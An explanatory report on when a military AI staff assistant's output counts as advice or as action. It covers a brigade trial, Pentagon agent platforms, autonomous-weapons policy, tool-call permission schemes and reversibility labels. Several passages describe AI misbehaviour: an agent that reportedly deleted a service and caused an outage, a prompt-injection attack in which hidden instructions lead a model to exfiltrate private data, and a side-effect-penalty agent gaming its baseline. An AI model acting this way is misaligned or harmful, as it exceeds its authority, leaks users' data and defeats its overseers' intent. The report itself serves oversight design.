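# When an AI Staff Assistant's Output Is an Action and When It Is Advice

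## What a staff assistant produces and why the label matters

A staff assistant is an AI system that helps a military commander's staff with planning, drafting, queries and messages. Some of its outputs look like advice, such as a comparison of two routes or a paragraph for an officer to edit. Others look like action, such as a message to another unit or a request that moves a drone. Officers, lawyers and engineers would disagree about how to label many of the outputs in between. The label matters because armed forces put looser rules on software that advises than on software that acts. People have drawn the line in different places. An output might count as action when it leaves the assistant's own workspace, when nobody can undo its effect, when someone acts on it without a real check, when it affects people who never asked for it, or when it amounts to an order rather than a suggestion.

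### Commanders, staffs and orders

A headquarters divides its work between one person who decides and many who prepare. US Army doctrine calls planning commander driven and staff supported, as three captains of the 101st Airborne Division explain in an article for the Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point. The commander frames the problem, defines the end state, picks the decisive operation and accepts the risk. The staff updates estimates, compares options, coordinates the units' timing and turns the commander's guidance into documents that units can carry out. In *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations*, Jensen and Strohmeyer trace this arrangement back about two centuries to Napoleon's army and argue that smaller staffs with AI should replace it because the old kind is too slow.

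Much of the staff's work ends in an order, and three kinds matter here. A warning order gives subordinate units the likely task, place and time so that they can start preparing before the plan is complete. An operations order is the full directive, with five paragraphs (situation, mission, execution, sustainment, command and signal) and annexes, and it lets several units carry out one plan together. A fragmentary order amends an operations order already in force and contains only what has changed, such as a later start time or a new boundary between two battalions. A draft of any of these binds nobody until someone with the authority issues it, even if the draft matches the final version word for word.

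### The rotation at Fort Polk

The three captains served on the staff of the division's 3rd Brigade when it used AI tools during a rotation at the Joint Readiness Training Center at Fort Polk, Louisiana, where brigades train for war. Twelve hours into one planning cycle, the lead plans officer stood at a map and talked through a defensive operation for twenty minutes. The intelligence and fire support officers added detail, and a transcription tool recorded them. Thirty minutes later, the staff had a first draft of a brigade operations order in the Army's format.

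Over the rotation the brigade produced three complete operations orders, each in roughly 23 hours. The Army's rule of thumb leaves two-thirds of the available time to subordinate units, so a brigade that spends 23 hours on its own planning needs about 69 hours between receiving a mission and executing it. Earlier in the process, one tool extracted tasks, limits and deadlines from the division's order, and the brigade sent its battalions a warning order within an hour of receiving the division's order. The executive officer used another tool to generate awkward questions for the staff, such as what would happen to the artillery plan if the main attack broke through half an hour early.

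The plans officer, the operations officer and the commander developed the courses of action (the alternative plans a commander chooses from) without AI. Nobody used AI to settle the commander's intent, choose the decisive operation, authorize fires, accept risk or sign orders.

In the drafts, officers found wrong unit designations, phase lines in the wrong order, and control measures (the named lines, points and areas that regulate movement and fire) that sounded right but appeared nowhere in the original order. Some calculations of movement time were off by 30 to 60 minutes. The captains credit the section chiefs for refusing to treat the output as validated, and they warn that any one of these mistakes in a published order could have led to a missed link-up or to troops firing on their own side.

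This account comes from participants, who give no count of the errors and had no second brigade for comparison. Their list cannot include errors that nobody noticed, and the network was connected, unclassified and not under attack. Still, it is telling that all the listed errors were in drafts, which almost anyone would class as advice. An invented phase line in a draft does no harm while a section chief is reading closely. If the chief is tired and misses it, the draft goes out to the battalions with the error in it, even though the machine's output is the same in both cases.

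An AI agent's advice may go to another piece of software before a person reads it. *Enhancing Mission Analysis* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) describes a smaller trial of AI agents at the Army's Command and General Staff College. Mission analysis is the planning step in which a staff works out what its orders require, what the enemy may do and what it still needs to know. Fourteen students did it the usual way in about five hours, while two others did it with AI agents in two. The experimenters rated the AI team's briefing 60 per cent equivalent to the human one, or 90 per cent without the slides that depended on maps and graphics. One agent assembled the briefing purely from the other agents' outputs and had no access to the original orders, so it had no way to catch an earlier agent's omission. The finished briefing lacked risk assessments, which the experimenters attributed to gaps in their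 instructions.

### How text becomes an effect

A language model produces text, which reaches a database or a radio network only if other software sends it there. The steps are similar in most systems of this kind. Suppose a planner types that the brigade needs a bridge watched at dawn.

1. The runtime, which is the software around the model that carries out or blocks its tool calls, supplies the model with the planner's words and a list of available tools. Each entry has a name, a line on what the tool is for, and the fields it needs. A tool for requesting sensor coverage might need a location, a start time, a duration and a priority.
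2. The model produces a tool call: a short block of structured text with the tool's name and a value for each field. Nothing outside has changed yet.
3. The runtime checks that the block is well formed and compares it with its permissions. Depending on how an administrator has set it up, it runs the call, refuses it, or holds it until the planner presses a button.
4. If the call goes through, the runtime passes it to the outside system, under the planner's account or one that belongs to the assistant. Here the outside system is a queue of sensor requests. The queue records the request and a drone's schedule changes.
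5. The outside system returns a result, perhaps a confirmation number. The runtime adds this to the model's text, and the model produces either another tool call or a reply to the planner.

An agent, in the current use of the word, is a model that goes round this loop as often as a task requires. (Official definitions differ, and some of them build in a view of what counts as acting.)

The model does the same thing in the second step whether the tool saves a note or sends an order to four battalions, so no one can tell from the text alone whether an output is advice. An administrator who connects a tool for sending, or removes the approval button, turns advice into action without changing the model. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon workers vibe-code 100,000 AI ‘agents’ to use on unclassified networks* describes a civilian case in which an Amazon agent called Kiro reportedly upgraded a software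 service by deleting it and starting again, which caused a 13-hour outage. The model's plan, however flawed, could cause damage only because the third step let the agent delete the service without anyone's permission.

Calls that only read data can also have effects. If an outside system logs the calls, it will record what the assistant looked for and when, and its owner may be interested in that information.

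### How many agents, and what the Pentagon says of them

Loops like this are already common in the US military, though so far mostly for office work. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's portal to commercial AI models, opened in December 2025 to more than 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors. It began with Google's Gemini and added ChatGPT and Grok in August 2026, all for unclassified work (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). In the spring the portal gained Agent Designer, which lets people who cannot program create an agent by describing a task in ordinary language. *Launch of Agent Designer*, from the Department of War (now a second name for the Department of Defense), promised agents that handle multi-step tasks and that staff can share with their teams for immediate use.

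An official told Breaking Defense in April that within five weeks personnel had built over 103,000 agents and run 1.1 million sessions, about 180,000 a week. That averages fewer than eleven sessions per agent, so many agents were probably experiments that their makers soon dropped. Defense One's *How to scale agents across defense and national security agencies* gives a later figure of more than half a million custom agents, but Google, which sells the tool, sponsored that page.

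Counts of users are less consistent. In September 2026, a deputy undersecretary of defense said that 1.7 million people had ever used GenAI.mil and that about half a million of them used AI nearly every day, according to *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’* (Harper, 2026). A day later, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) attributed that weekly figure to a top official. The two counts are hard to reconcile, since a platform cannot have more users in a week than it has ever had. The officials may have counted different things, or one may have had older data. Either way, use has grown since April, when DefenseScoop's *Pentagon uses GenAI.mil to create 100K agents* reported a total of 1.2 million users. Harper also reports plans to put the most advanced models on the secret and top-secret networks, where operational planning takes place.

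These totals don't separate agents that draft text from agents that send it. The official told Breaking Defense that the popular agents draft after-action reports and staff estimates, and used the word "draft" because a person should review the text before submitting it. Whether this output is "advice" depends on that review, which the software may or may not enforce.

Agent Network, a separate Pentagon project, is closer to combat. Its agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and offer commanders targeting options within seconds. The Pentagon's announcement, quoted in Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*, states that the system does not select or strike targets by itself and "ensures commanders remain in charge of every decision". By that description, everything Agent Network produces is advice. But its agents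 make a great many calls to other systems before a commander sees any option, and the description does not specify how long the commander has to reject one. A defence intelligence official outside the project told Defense One that just keeping track of how every agent in the department performs is a major challenge.

### What hangs on the label

The label most immediately affects approval. A headquarters that treats every tool call as an action will spend the hours the assistant saved at Fort Polk on approving tool calls, and people who approve two hundred a day stop reading them. If it treats everything short of a weapon release as advice, messages and requests will go out without anyone having decided to send them. The Fort Polk captains want brigades to sort outputs by type of document. The brigades' standing procedures would bar AI from writing the commander's intent, or anything else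 that needs an approving authority, without explicit human validation, and would name a validator for each type. A staff could adopt this rule tomorrow, but it would treat a document the same way whether it is in a private folder or in one that four battalions read.

The label also affects who is responsible for the result. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a defence official says that responsibility for lawful use lies with the human operator and the chain of command, not the software. That doesn't identify which person is responsible. When an output is advice, the natural choice is the officer who adopts it. When the assistant has acted, there may be no such officer, and responsibility could fall on the planner who typed the request, the administrator who connected the tool, or the commander who allowed the arrangement. NSPM-11, a June 2026 presidential memorandum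 on AI in national security, holds commanders at every level personally accountable, but according to Small Wars Journal's summary (2026), only for ensuring that AI does not censor speech, embed ideological bias or enable unauthorized surveillance.

In the United States, the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), governs autonomous weapons. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Three senior officials must also approve most autonomous weapon systems before formal development and again before fielding. The directive's first version, from 2012, defined a weapon system as autonomous if, once activated, it "can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator". The 2023 version drops the word "human" but defines an operator as a person, as Human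 Rights Watch (2023) pointed out, so the meaning is the same.

The directive does not apply to unarmed platforms, cyberspace capabilities, or autonomous systems that are not weapon systems. An assistant that ranks targets is exempt as long as it counts as planning software, even if a missile battery fires at the targets in the order listed. The missile would probably count as semi-autonomous. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that a semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected, and such weapons do not have to go through the senior review. The definition sets no minimum for the time or attention the operator gives to selecting a target. If pressing "approve" on a machine's suggestion counts as selecting, an officer can select a target in a few seconds, and neither the assistant nor the weapon has to go through the strictest procedure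 in the directive.

Several people want to close that gap. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the software linking detection to attack should count as a weapon system in its own right. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) favours updating the existing definitions instead. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that Senator Ruben Gallego asked the defence secretary how a revised directive would guard against the risks of targeting recommendations from decision-support software. A Senate draft of the annual defence bill reaches further into staff work and would forbid the military to use AI to plan attacks without appropriate human judgment, though NOTUS notes that the draft does not specify what that judgment would involve.

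The directive may be about to change. NSPM-11, signed on 5 June 2026, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update it and ordered annual reviews after that. The deadline passed in early September, but the Pentagon does not seem to have announced a new text by early December, which leaves the January 2023 version as the latest one known to the public. The Pentagon must notify the defence committees in Congress within 30 days of any change, so legislators could learn of a revision before the public does.

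### Eight test outputs

A proposed line between advice and action is hard to judge in the abstract, so this report applies each proposal to the same eight invented outputs, listed below. A single assistant in a brigade headquarters produces all eight at the request of one planner.

1. Comparison. The assistant sets out three courses of action side by side, with the strengths and risks of each. Only the planner sees them.
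2. Private draft. The assistant writes an operations order and saves it in the planner's own folder.
3. Shared draft. The assistant saves the same order, word for word, in a folder that subordinate units read. Nobody has told those units to act on it.
4. Partner query. The assistant puts a read-only question to an ally's database. It changes no data there, but the database logs the question.
5. Sensor request. The assistant places a request for coverage in a queue that accepts requests automatically, with no person in between.
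6. Approved list. The assistant ranks a set of targets, and an officer approves each one within seconds.
7. Sent message. The assistant sends a neighbouring unit a message that asks it to hold a road.
8. Issued order. The assistant publishes an order in the commander's name. No officer has read it.

Most people would call the comparison advice and the issued order an action, so a criterion that classifies either one differently needs a strong justification. The other outputs are harder to classify. The private draft and the shared draft contain identical words, so they can't be distinguished by content alone. The partner query and the sensor request both go through without anyone's approval, but the query leaves a line in a log and the request moves an aircraft. The approved list has the most human involvement of the eight, since an officer decides on every entry, but it is also the most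 likely to result in someone's death.

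## Whether the output leaves the assistant's boundary

The boundary criterion sorts the eight outputs by where they end up. The comparison stays on the planner's screen, while the sensor request goes into someone else's queue. An output is an action if it changes something outside a declared boundary by a route other than the user reading it and deciding what to do. The boundary normally encloses the assistant and its user's private workspace, but an organisation could declare a wider or narrower one.

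The criterion needs its exception for output that a user reads before deciding what to do. Without the exception, a comparison of three routes would count as an action, because a planner reads it and picks a route, and a battalion then drives that route.

### Two cases with the same decision

A more exact version of the criterion compares a case where the assistant produces the output with one where it does not. Everything up to that moment is the same in both cases, including the planner's request. The planner also makes the same decision in both. If the planner reads the output and chooses the northern route, the planner in the other case also chooses the northern route and carries out the choice by hand. If the world outside the boundary still differs between the two cases, the output was an action.

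In symbols, let W(o, d) be the state of everything outside the boundary when the assistant produces output o and the user then decides d, and let ∅ stand for no output. The output is an action if

W(o, d) ≠ W(∅, d)

for the decision d that the user actually makes. Statisticians call a difference of this kind a controlled direct effect. Holding d fixed blocks the path through the user's mind, so any remaining difference must have travelled another way.

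The planner asked for the message to be sent but didn't read it first, and so never decided to send that wording. The message is an action because, without the assistant's output, the neighbouring unit would not have received a request to hold a road. If the runtime instead holds the message until the planner has read it and pressed a button to approve it, the output is advice. A planner who has decided to send that text could have typed it, so the neighbouring unit would receive the same request either way. An approval button therefore changes the output from an action to advice, however briefly the planner looks at the screen.

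Whoever applies the test also has to choose when to compare the two cases. After a month, almost any output will have changed something, and the label will come too late to help anyone decide whether to ask for approval. Comparing as soon as the runtime finishes the call gives an answer in time but misses slower effects. They also need a list of the changes that count, such as new records, messages and movements, because every output has some physical effect, such as using electricity.

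### The model and the software around it

A model's text takes effect through the runtime that connects it to other systems. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) describes an agent as a predictive core joined to an engineered runtime. The core is a model trained mainly to predict text written by people. The runtime carries out or blocks tool calls, stores memory, retries failed calls and determines when the agent stops. The name refers to Descartes's division of mind from body, but the paper uses it only to describe software. Brains have no such division, because the parts that predict are not functionally separate from the parts that move muscles and store memories.

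The model can reach the outside only through short structured text. In an example from the Model Context Protocol (2026), an open standard for connecting models to outside tools, a tool call consists mainly of a tool's name, "search", and one search term, "otters". Because requests take this form, engineers can record every one and refuse those they don't want.

*From Intent to Execution Grant* (Wu, Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a formal checkpoint where output leaves the assistant's boundary. It defines an execution boundary as the last point, within a stated scope, at which a system can still deny a proposed action before it has an outside effect. The action must by then be in its final form, with every detail filled in, because an approval may cover an earlier version. If an officer approves an order at 0900 and the model moves a phase line at 0905, the approval no longer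 counts. Each permission covers one exact action and can be used only once. In each of 100 trials built around money transfers, 32 attempts to use the same permission arrived together and exactly one succeeded.

Wu and colleagues present their small test as evidence that a program can follow the rules, and they don't claim that the program is ready for real use. They leave whoever installs the system to make sure that no other path leads outside. A checkpoint on sending messages achieves little if the assistant can write freely to a folder that forwards its contents by email. *PARALLAX* (Fokou, 2026) calls for a stricter separation, in which the part that reasons has no means of executing anything.

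The join between model and runtime may become less useful to examine. Developers increasingly train models on the results of the models' own tool use, so the models learn behaviors that engineers used to write into the runtime, such as when to stop or how to recover from an error. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* also predicts that laboratories will sell the model and runtime as one product. A brigade that buys such a product may be unable to inspect the join, but it can still control which folders, queues and radio networks the product connects to.

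### Five places to draw the line

An organisation could put the boundary around the model, the runtime, the user's workspace, the headquarters network or the whole force. The table shows how three of the test outputs change class as the boundary moves outward. It gives each output's class at the moment the call finishes, assuming the shared folder is on the brigade's own servers.

| Boundary drawn around | Private draft | Shared draft | Sent message |
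|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Action | Action | Action |
| The runtime | Action | Action | Action |
| The user's workspace | Advice | Action | Action |
| The headquarters network | Advice | Advice | Action |
| The force as a whole | Advice | Advice | Advice |

If the boundary includes only the model, even the comparison is an action, because the runtime has to display the text. This boundary is useless for deciding what needs approval, but it suits a security engineer who assumes that an attacker may have taken control of the model and wants to examine all its output. If the boundary also includes the runtime, the comparison is advice, as long as the conversation window is part of the runtime. Saving a draft in the planner's own folder is still an action, and few planners would put up with approving every save.

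The two drafts are on opposite sides of the workspace boundary because only the planner can open the private one, while four battalions can open the shared one as soon as the assistant saves it.

A line around the headquarters network is easier to enforce, since the network probably has a firewall at its edge already. But it classifies the shared draft as advice, even though a battalion logistics officer who finds an operations order in the folder may well start moving fuel. If the line is drawn around the whole force, the message to the neighbouring unit counts as internal traffic. So does the issued order at the moment of publication, which is a bad result because the order is the clearest action of the eight. Only the partner query plainly crosses this line when the call finishes, so the line might suit an officer concerned only with what foreign governments can learn.

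The workspace is the best of the five boundaries for a staff assistant. Under it, the comparison and the private draft are advice, while the shared draft, sensor request, sent message and issued order are actions. The approved list is also advice, because its effects pass through an officer who reads it and decides. The officer counts as the user here, since the list is meant for that person. Whether the partner query is an action depends on whether a line in an ally's log counts as a change.

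### Labels that engineers already use

Web engineers have long made a similar distinction. Every request under HTTP, the standard by which browsers and servers communicate, names a method, and IANA's official registry marks each method as safe or not. The current text of the standard, announced in June 2022 (RFC Editor, 2022), defines a method as safe if it is essentially read-only, so that the client neither requests nor expects any change on the server. GET, which fetches a page, is safe, while POST, which can submit a form, and DELETE are not. The distinction lets a browser follow a link without asking the user and treat a purchase differently.

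The standard recently gained another safe method. *The HTTP QUERY Method* (Reschke, Snell and Bishop, 2026) defines a request that carries a detailed question in its body and asks the server to process it safely. InfoQ's *IETF Publishes RFC 10008, Adding the QUERY Method for Safe Requests* (2026) explains that GET has to put the question in the web address, where it runs into length limits and leaks into access logs. POST can carry the question in its body, but other software can't tell from the method that the request only reads. An earlier draft, IETF's *The HTTP QUERY Method* (2025), describes the new method as safe with regard to the resource that the request names. Safety therefore depends on which resource is named, much as whether an assistant's output is an action depends on where its boundary is declared to be.

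The Model Context Protocol applies the idea to AI tools. The supplier of a tool can attach four hints to it, and two of them bear on the boundary. The Model Context Protocol's Python library defines them as follows:

- The read-only hint is true if the tool does not modify its environment. Its default is false.
- The open-world hint is true if the tool may interact with an open world of external entities, and false if its domain is closed. Its default is true. A web search tool is the library's example of an open world, and a memory tool its example of a closed one.

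The other two hints cover whether a change is destructive and whether repeating a call has any further effect, which matter more for recovery than for boundaries. A tool with no hints gets the cautious defaults, so a client (the application that uses the tool) should assume that the tool changes things and reaches outside. In a post on these hints, the Model Context Protocol (2026) project reports that clients vary in how strictly they follow those defaults and that many suppliers omit the hints. Until May 2026, the project's own reference server, an example for developers, had hints on only one of its 18 tools. The contributor olaservo noted this in *feat(everything): add tool-level annotations to get-annotated-message* (2026), the code change that added the rest.

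The hints also come from the party that supplies the tool, which may be careless or hostile. A server can declare a tool read-only and then delete the user's files. The library's documentation therefore warns clients never to base decisions about using a tool on hints from a server they don't trust. Justin Spahr-Summers, a co-creator of the protocol, asked during the original review what a client could do with a flag it couldn't rely on. The compromise was to call everything a hint and let each client decide how much weight to give it. To guarantee that data stays inside, the Model Context Protocol project recommends network controls or sandboxing, which confines a program to a sealed-off area. A brigade might reasonably rely on hints from a server that its own division runs and ignore hints from a contractor's server.

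Even trustworthy hints would be too coarse for staff work, because they describe a tool rather than a particular call. One tool for saving files could produce both the private draft and the shared draft, with only the folder name differing, so no label on the tool can separate them. The runtime has to check the destination in each call against a list of folders that only the planner can open. The Model Context Protocol's interest group on annotations has considered whether hints should be able to change while a system is running, but it has not reached a decision.

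### Reads that give something away

A label like "safe" can be very misleading for a partner query. Suppose the assistant asks an ally's database for the load limit of one bridge, and then for the depth of the river on either side of it. These queries change none of the ally's maps, but anyone who reads the log can see that an American brigade is interested in crossing there, perhaps a day before the brigade tells its own battalions.

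This would still be a safe request under HTTP, because the definition depends on what the client asks for, and the client did not ask for a log entry. Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations*, the equivalent documentation for another programming language, is stricter. It describes read-only tools as having no side effects beyond the use of computing resources, and as never creating data in any system. Taken literally, that would mean a database that logs its queries cannot offer a read-only tool. In practice, a developer would almost certainly mark the query as read-only, and might also mark it as closed-world, since a single ally's database is a well-defined domain. A client that relied on both hints could then send the question without asking anyone, even though it informs a foreign government more directly than any of the other seven outputs.

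The new HTTP method would not help much here. It moves the question out of the web address, and so out of logs that record only addresses, but the ally's server still receives the question and can keep it.

Other leaks come from combinations of tools. The Model Context Protocol project discusses what the programmer Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate outside. An attacker hides an instruction in a document or calendar entry, and the model follows it and sends the private data out through any available channel. Researchers have demonstrated the attack with a malicious calendar event and a tool that runs code. A query to an outside database can also leak data through its search terms, even if the tool only reads. Data has even leaked when a reply was displayed, because the display software automatically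 fetched an image from a web address that contained the data.

The boundary criterion can handle the partner query if a log entry counts as a change whenever someone outside the boundary can read it and learn something from it. The query is then an action. A search of the planner's own files is still advice, even if the planner's computer logs it. Counting every log entry, even those that only a system administrator will see, would make most of an assistant's reading an action and give the planner too many requests to approve. A runtime could also apply a stricter rule to risky combinations, such as blocking outside queries once a session has read intelligence reports. The Model Context Protocol project suggests a similar rule as one use for its hints.

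### Memory and other agents

Many assistants keep notes for later sessions. A note saved on Monday that the eastern bridge is closed may affect an order drafted on Thursday, after engineers have reopened the bridge. Saving the note changes nothing outside the workspace, so the criterion classes it as internal, consistent with the protocol's example of a memory tool as a closed world. This is acceptable while the memory serves one planner, because anything that later leaves the workspace is tested separately. If several officers share the assistant, a note written during one planner's session changes what another officer reads, so shared memory belongs outside the boundary, along with shared folders. The Pentagon's Agent Designer lets staff share agents with their teams, so an administrator would need to know whether sharing an agent also shares its notes.

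Outputs that go to other software need separate treatment, because the criterion counts an output as advice only if a user reads it and decides what to do. A comparison shown to a planner is advice, but the same comparison is an action if it goes to a neighbouring headquarters' scheduling agent that books trucks from it without anyone reading it. If the second agent is inside the same boundary, as with the agents that built a briefing from one another's work at the Command and General Staff College, the handover is internal and the criterion applies to the final output. Errors can still build up along the way, and the criterion does not detect them.

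Zhelun Wu's *Never the Number* (2026) explains why a machine reader is a poor substitute for a human one. In its opening example, a sales manager wants a figure from a database that she cannot query herself. If a language model writes the query, she cannot check it, and a wrong answer looks exactly like a right one. A software agent that acts on the figure is in the same position, with less recourse. Wu's rule is that a component capable of making things up may influence which action a system proposes but never which one it executes. The system puts the interpreted request into plain language, a person confirms it, and from then on only fixed, predictable code runs. Wu derived the design from a system that ran for two years at Apple, but discloses no figures for its accuracy or use, so the case for the design rests on the reasoning.

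A staff could apply the rule to the sensor request. The model would infer from the planner's words that the bridge needs watching at dawn, the planner would confirm the place and time, and ordinary software would file the request. The drawback is that the software would have to reject any request that doesn't fit its form.

### Advice that works through the reader

The exemption for readers is also the easiest part of the criterion to attack, since advice exists to change what people do. A comparison that leaves out the best route can send a brigade down a worse one, which matters far more than a redundant entry in a drone queue. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* argues that even systems with no power to act can exert control through their recommendations, which shape what people believe, what options they see and what they prioritize. Biased advice can do large-scale harm without any tool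 calls. On this view, the boundary criterion sorts outputs by how they are transmitted and ignores the main way they have influence, through the people who read them.

Defenders of the criterion can reply that a person's decision comes between the advice and any action taken on it. The planner can compare the routes with a map, ask the engineers, or throw the page away, whereas a neighbouring unit cannot stop a message that has already been sent. An organisation also needs a category for influence that someone can refuse. If everything that changes a reader's mind counts as an action, then so do the weather report and the map, and the label no longer helps anyone decide what needs approval. Advice can be exempt and still be dangerous, because the exemption implies only that responsibility for the next step has passed to the reader.

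I think the reply succeeds for the comparison and fails for the approved list.

The officer in that example approves each target within seconds. If the comparison of cases holds fixed the decision to strike a bridge and then a depot, the same strikes follow with or without the list, so the list counts as advice. But an officer who approves whatever appears makes no decision independent of the list, so the comparison should instead hold fixed the habit of approving. Swapping the third target for the ninth then changes which building a missile hits, and the list functions like an action. The boundary criterion cannot distinguish between these two kinds of officer, because the difference depends on how much time and information the officer has and whether the officer ever refuses a target.

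### Who gets to draw the line

Another objection is that the criterion settles nothing, because whoever declares the boundary also decides the answer. The table supports this, since the same sent message is an action under four of the lines and advice under the fifth. An office that wants its assistant in service quickly has a reason to declare a wide boundary, and can then truthfully report that the assistant never acts. The open-world hint is similarly loose. The Model Context Protocol project acknowledges that "external" might mean anything beyond the local machine or anything beyond a company's network, depending on where the server runs.

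A boundary can be relative without being arbitrary, though, if the rule for placing it doesn't depend on the wishes of the people it constrains. One workable rule is that a place lies inside the boundary only if the user alone can read it and change it, apart from the administrators who maintain it. Under that rule, the planner's folder is inside, while the battalions' folder, the sensor queue and the ally's database are outside, whatever the assistant's developer would prefer. Someone other than the developer should also declare the boundary before the assistant goes into use, and check it against the actual permissions on each folder and queue.

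However, permissions can change after the assistant saves a draft. If the assistant saves private drafts in the planner's folder on Monday and an administrator gives four battalions access to the folder on Tuesday, the administrator has published the assistant's advice, possibly without knowing the drafts were there. The assistant makes no new tool call, so the runtime has nothing to stop.

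## Whether the effect can be undone

Suppose the administrator notices the mistake on Wednesday and closes the planner's folder to the four battalions. This restores Monday's permissions, but a logistics officer read the draft on Tuesday and may have moved fuel because of it. The draft getting out is enough to make the output an action under the boundary criterion. The reversibility criterion instead counts an output as an action if the people responsible for it cannot restore the earlier state, or can do so only with a lasting effect on someone else.

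This appeals to a busy headquarters because a planner would not have to approve changes that anyone could reverse in a minute, and could focus on the few that are permanent.

### Four kinds of undoing

People use the word "undo" for at least four different things, and an output may allow one of them but not the others.

- Restoring puts the world back in its earlier state. Deleting a new file that nobody has opened does this.
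- Compensating leaves the change in place and adds something to offset it. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, give the examples of sending a correction after a mistaken email and cancelling a ticket for a fee.
- Halting stops a process before it finishes. In June 2019 President Trump called off missile strikes on Iran ten minutes before they were due, as Baldor and Riechmann (2019) reported. Planes were already in the air and ships in position, according to WABE's *Trump Says Strike On Iran Was ‘Cocked And Loaded’*.
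- Erasing the consequences would remove everything that followed from the output, including what people learned from it and did about it. This is rarely possible once a second person is involved.

Software can easily present compensation as restoration. *Task-State Governance* (2026), a design for agents that operate applications through their screens, classes a cancellation message sent after a mistaken notification as compensation. Its rollback window marks the effects it cannot reverse, to avoid giving users an "illusion of complete reversibility". *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, distinguishes between rolling back an agent's stored facts, a half-finished task and an effect on the outside world, and finds that systems offer the third least often. Rolling back an assistant's memory can remove all trace of a message that the neighbouring unit still has.

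### Relative reachability

Before tool-using language models were common, researchers tried to express irreversibility as a number. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, wanted to train agents that finish a task without needless damage. Their measure compares the current state of the world with a baseline, such as the state it would be in if the agent had done nothing. It then averages how much harder each possible state has become to reach:

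d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) Σ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

Here s is the current state, s′ is the baseline, and the sum runs over every state x in the set S of possible states. R(s; x) measures how easily the agent could get from s to x, on a scale from 0 to 1. In the simplest version, R is 1 if the agent can get there and 0 if it can't, so d is the share of all states that the agent has cut off.

A simple example has four possible states: neither of two battalions has read a draft order, only the first has, only the second has, or both have. Reading the order cannot be undone. From the baseline, where neither has read it, all four states are reachable. Once the first battalion has read it, "neither" and "only the second" are out of reach, so d, the fraction of states no longer reachable, is 2/4 = 0.5. If both have read it, three states are out of reach and d = 0.75. An older measure, 1 − R(s; s′),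 measures only whether the agent can return to the baseline. It equals 1 in both cases, so it gives an agent that has shown the draft to one battalion no reason to keep it from the other.

The choice of baseline mattered as much as the formula. When Krakovna and colleagues compared the world with its starting state, an agent in a simulated sushi restaurant took a dish off the conveyor belt, because a customer eating it would have been irreversible. When they compared it with a world where the agent had never acted, another agent rescued a vase from a belt, collected its reward and put the vase back to be smashed, because the vase would have been smashed if the agent had never acted. They preferred to compare each action with doing nothing at that step, and to project both cases forward so that delayed effects count. With that baseline, relative reachability produced the desired behavior in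 all three of their main test worlds. Flo, summarizing later work for the Alignment Newsletter, describes the choice of baseline as a trade-off between penalizing delayed effects and avoiding incentives like the one to put the vase back.

The exact calculation compares every pair of states, so it is feasible only in small grid worlds. Nobody could list all the possible states of a brigade. The formula also gives every state the same weight, so losing an unread draft counts as much as losing a bridge. Krakovna (2018), a plainer account of the work in *AI Safety*, adds that people may also care about some effects that don't close off any options.

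### Five classes of tool call

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sort tool calls into five labeled classes instead of using a number, and suggest a rule for each class.

| Class | When it applies | Suggested rule |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | The call changes nothing outside, within a declared scope | Act |
| R1, restorable | The person or agent responsible can put the earlier state back exactly | Act, then notify |
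| R2, compensable | A known further step reaches an acceptable equivalent at a limited cost | Ask, or draw on a budget approved in advance |
| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs another person, an outside process or open-ended effort | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | The call discloses something, destroys it for good, or has another effect that nobody can recall or offset | Never act without authorization |

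An effect can be fully undone only if three conditions hold. A version history, or a copy made before the call, must contain the complete earlier state. Whoever is responsible must already have the authority to restore that state without anyone else's help. And no outsider can have seen, received or acted on the changed state.

If the assistant overwrites a paragraph of an operations order, a version history provides the record needed to undo the change. The planner still lacks the authority to undo it if only the operations officer may restore old versions. If a battalion has already read the new paragraph, restoring the old one does not undo the effect on the battalion.

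A call with several effects is classed by its worst effect, and a call that matches no record counts as R4. Unlike the protocol hints, the rules can also depend on a call's details, such as the folder where it saves a file.

### How the labels held up

Waghmare and Sufi, with AI assistance, labelled 536 tools from 20 Model Context Protocol servers. They placed 333 tools (62.1 per cent) in R0, 115 (21.5 per cent) in R4 and only 88 in the three classes between. These percentages are shares of tools, whereas Anthropic's estimate that 0.8 per cent were irreversible is a share of tool calls.

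They then converted the suppliers' hints into the same classes, which was possible for 481 tools. The results differed from their labels for 118 of them. The hints cannot express compensation, so they never produce R2. More worryingly, the hints put 20 tools below the level at which the five-class scheme would require approval, although the labels put those tools above it. For ten of those 20, the hints implied no effect, but the label was R4.

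That comparison is only as reliable as the labels, which are drafts. Sufi, one of the two authors, rated 148 of a sample of 150, and 75 of those ratings matched the existing label. An AI system had proposed 139 of the ratings, which Sufi approved in batches, so this wasn't an independent check.

Most of the disagreements were in the middle classes, though. Sufi agreed with 28 of the 34 labels in R0 and 30 of the 34 in R4, but with only 17 of the 80 in between. Of the 31 tools labelled restorable, Sufi moved all but one to a higher class. The sample over-represents the difficult cases because it included every R1 and R2 tool, and weighting the results by class size would raise the match from about half to roughly three-quarters. Still, the middle classes were meant to be the scheme's improvement on a simple division between reading and writing, and its own author could not apply them consistently.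 Much of the disagreement was about whether an outsider might have seen the change and who could reverse it.

### Approvals in recorded runs

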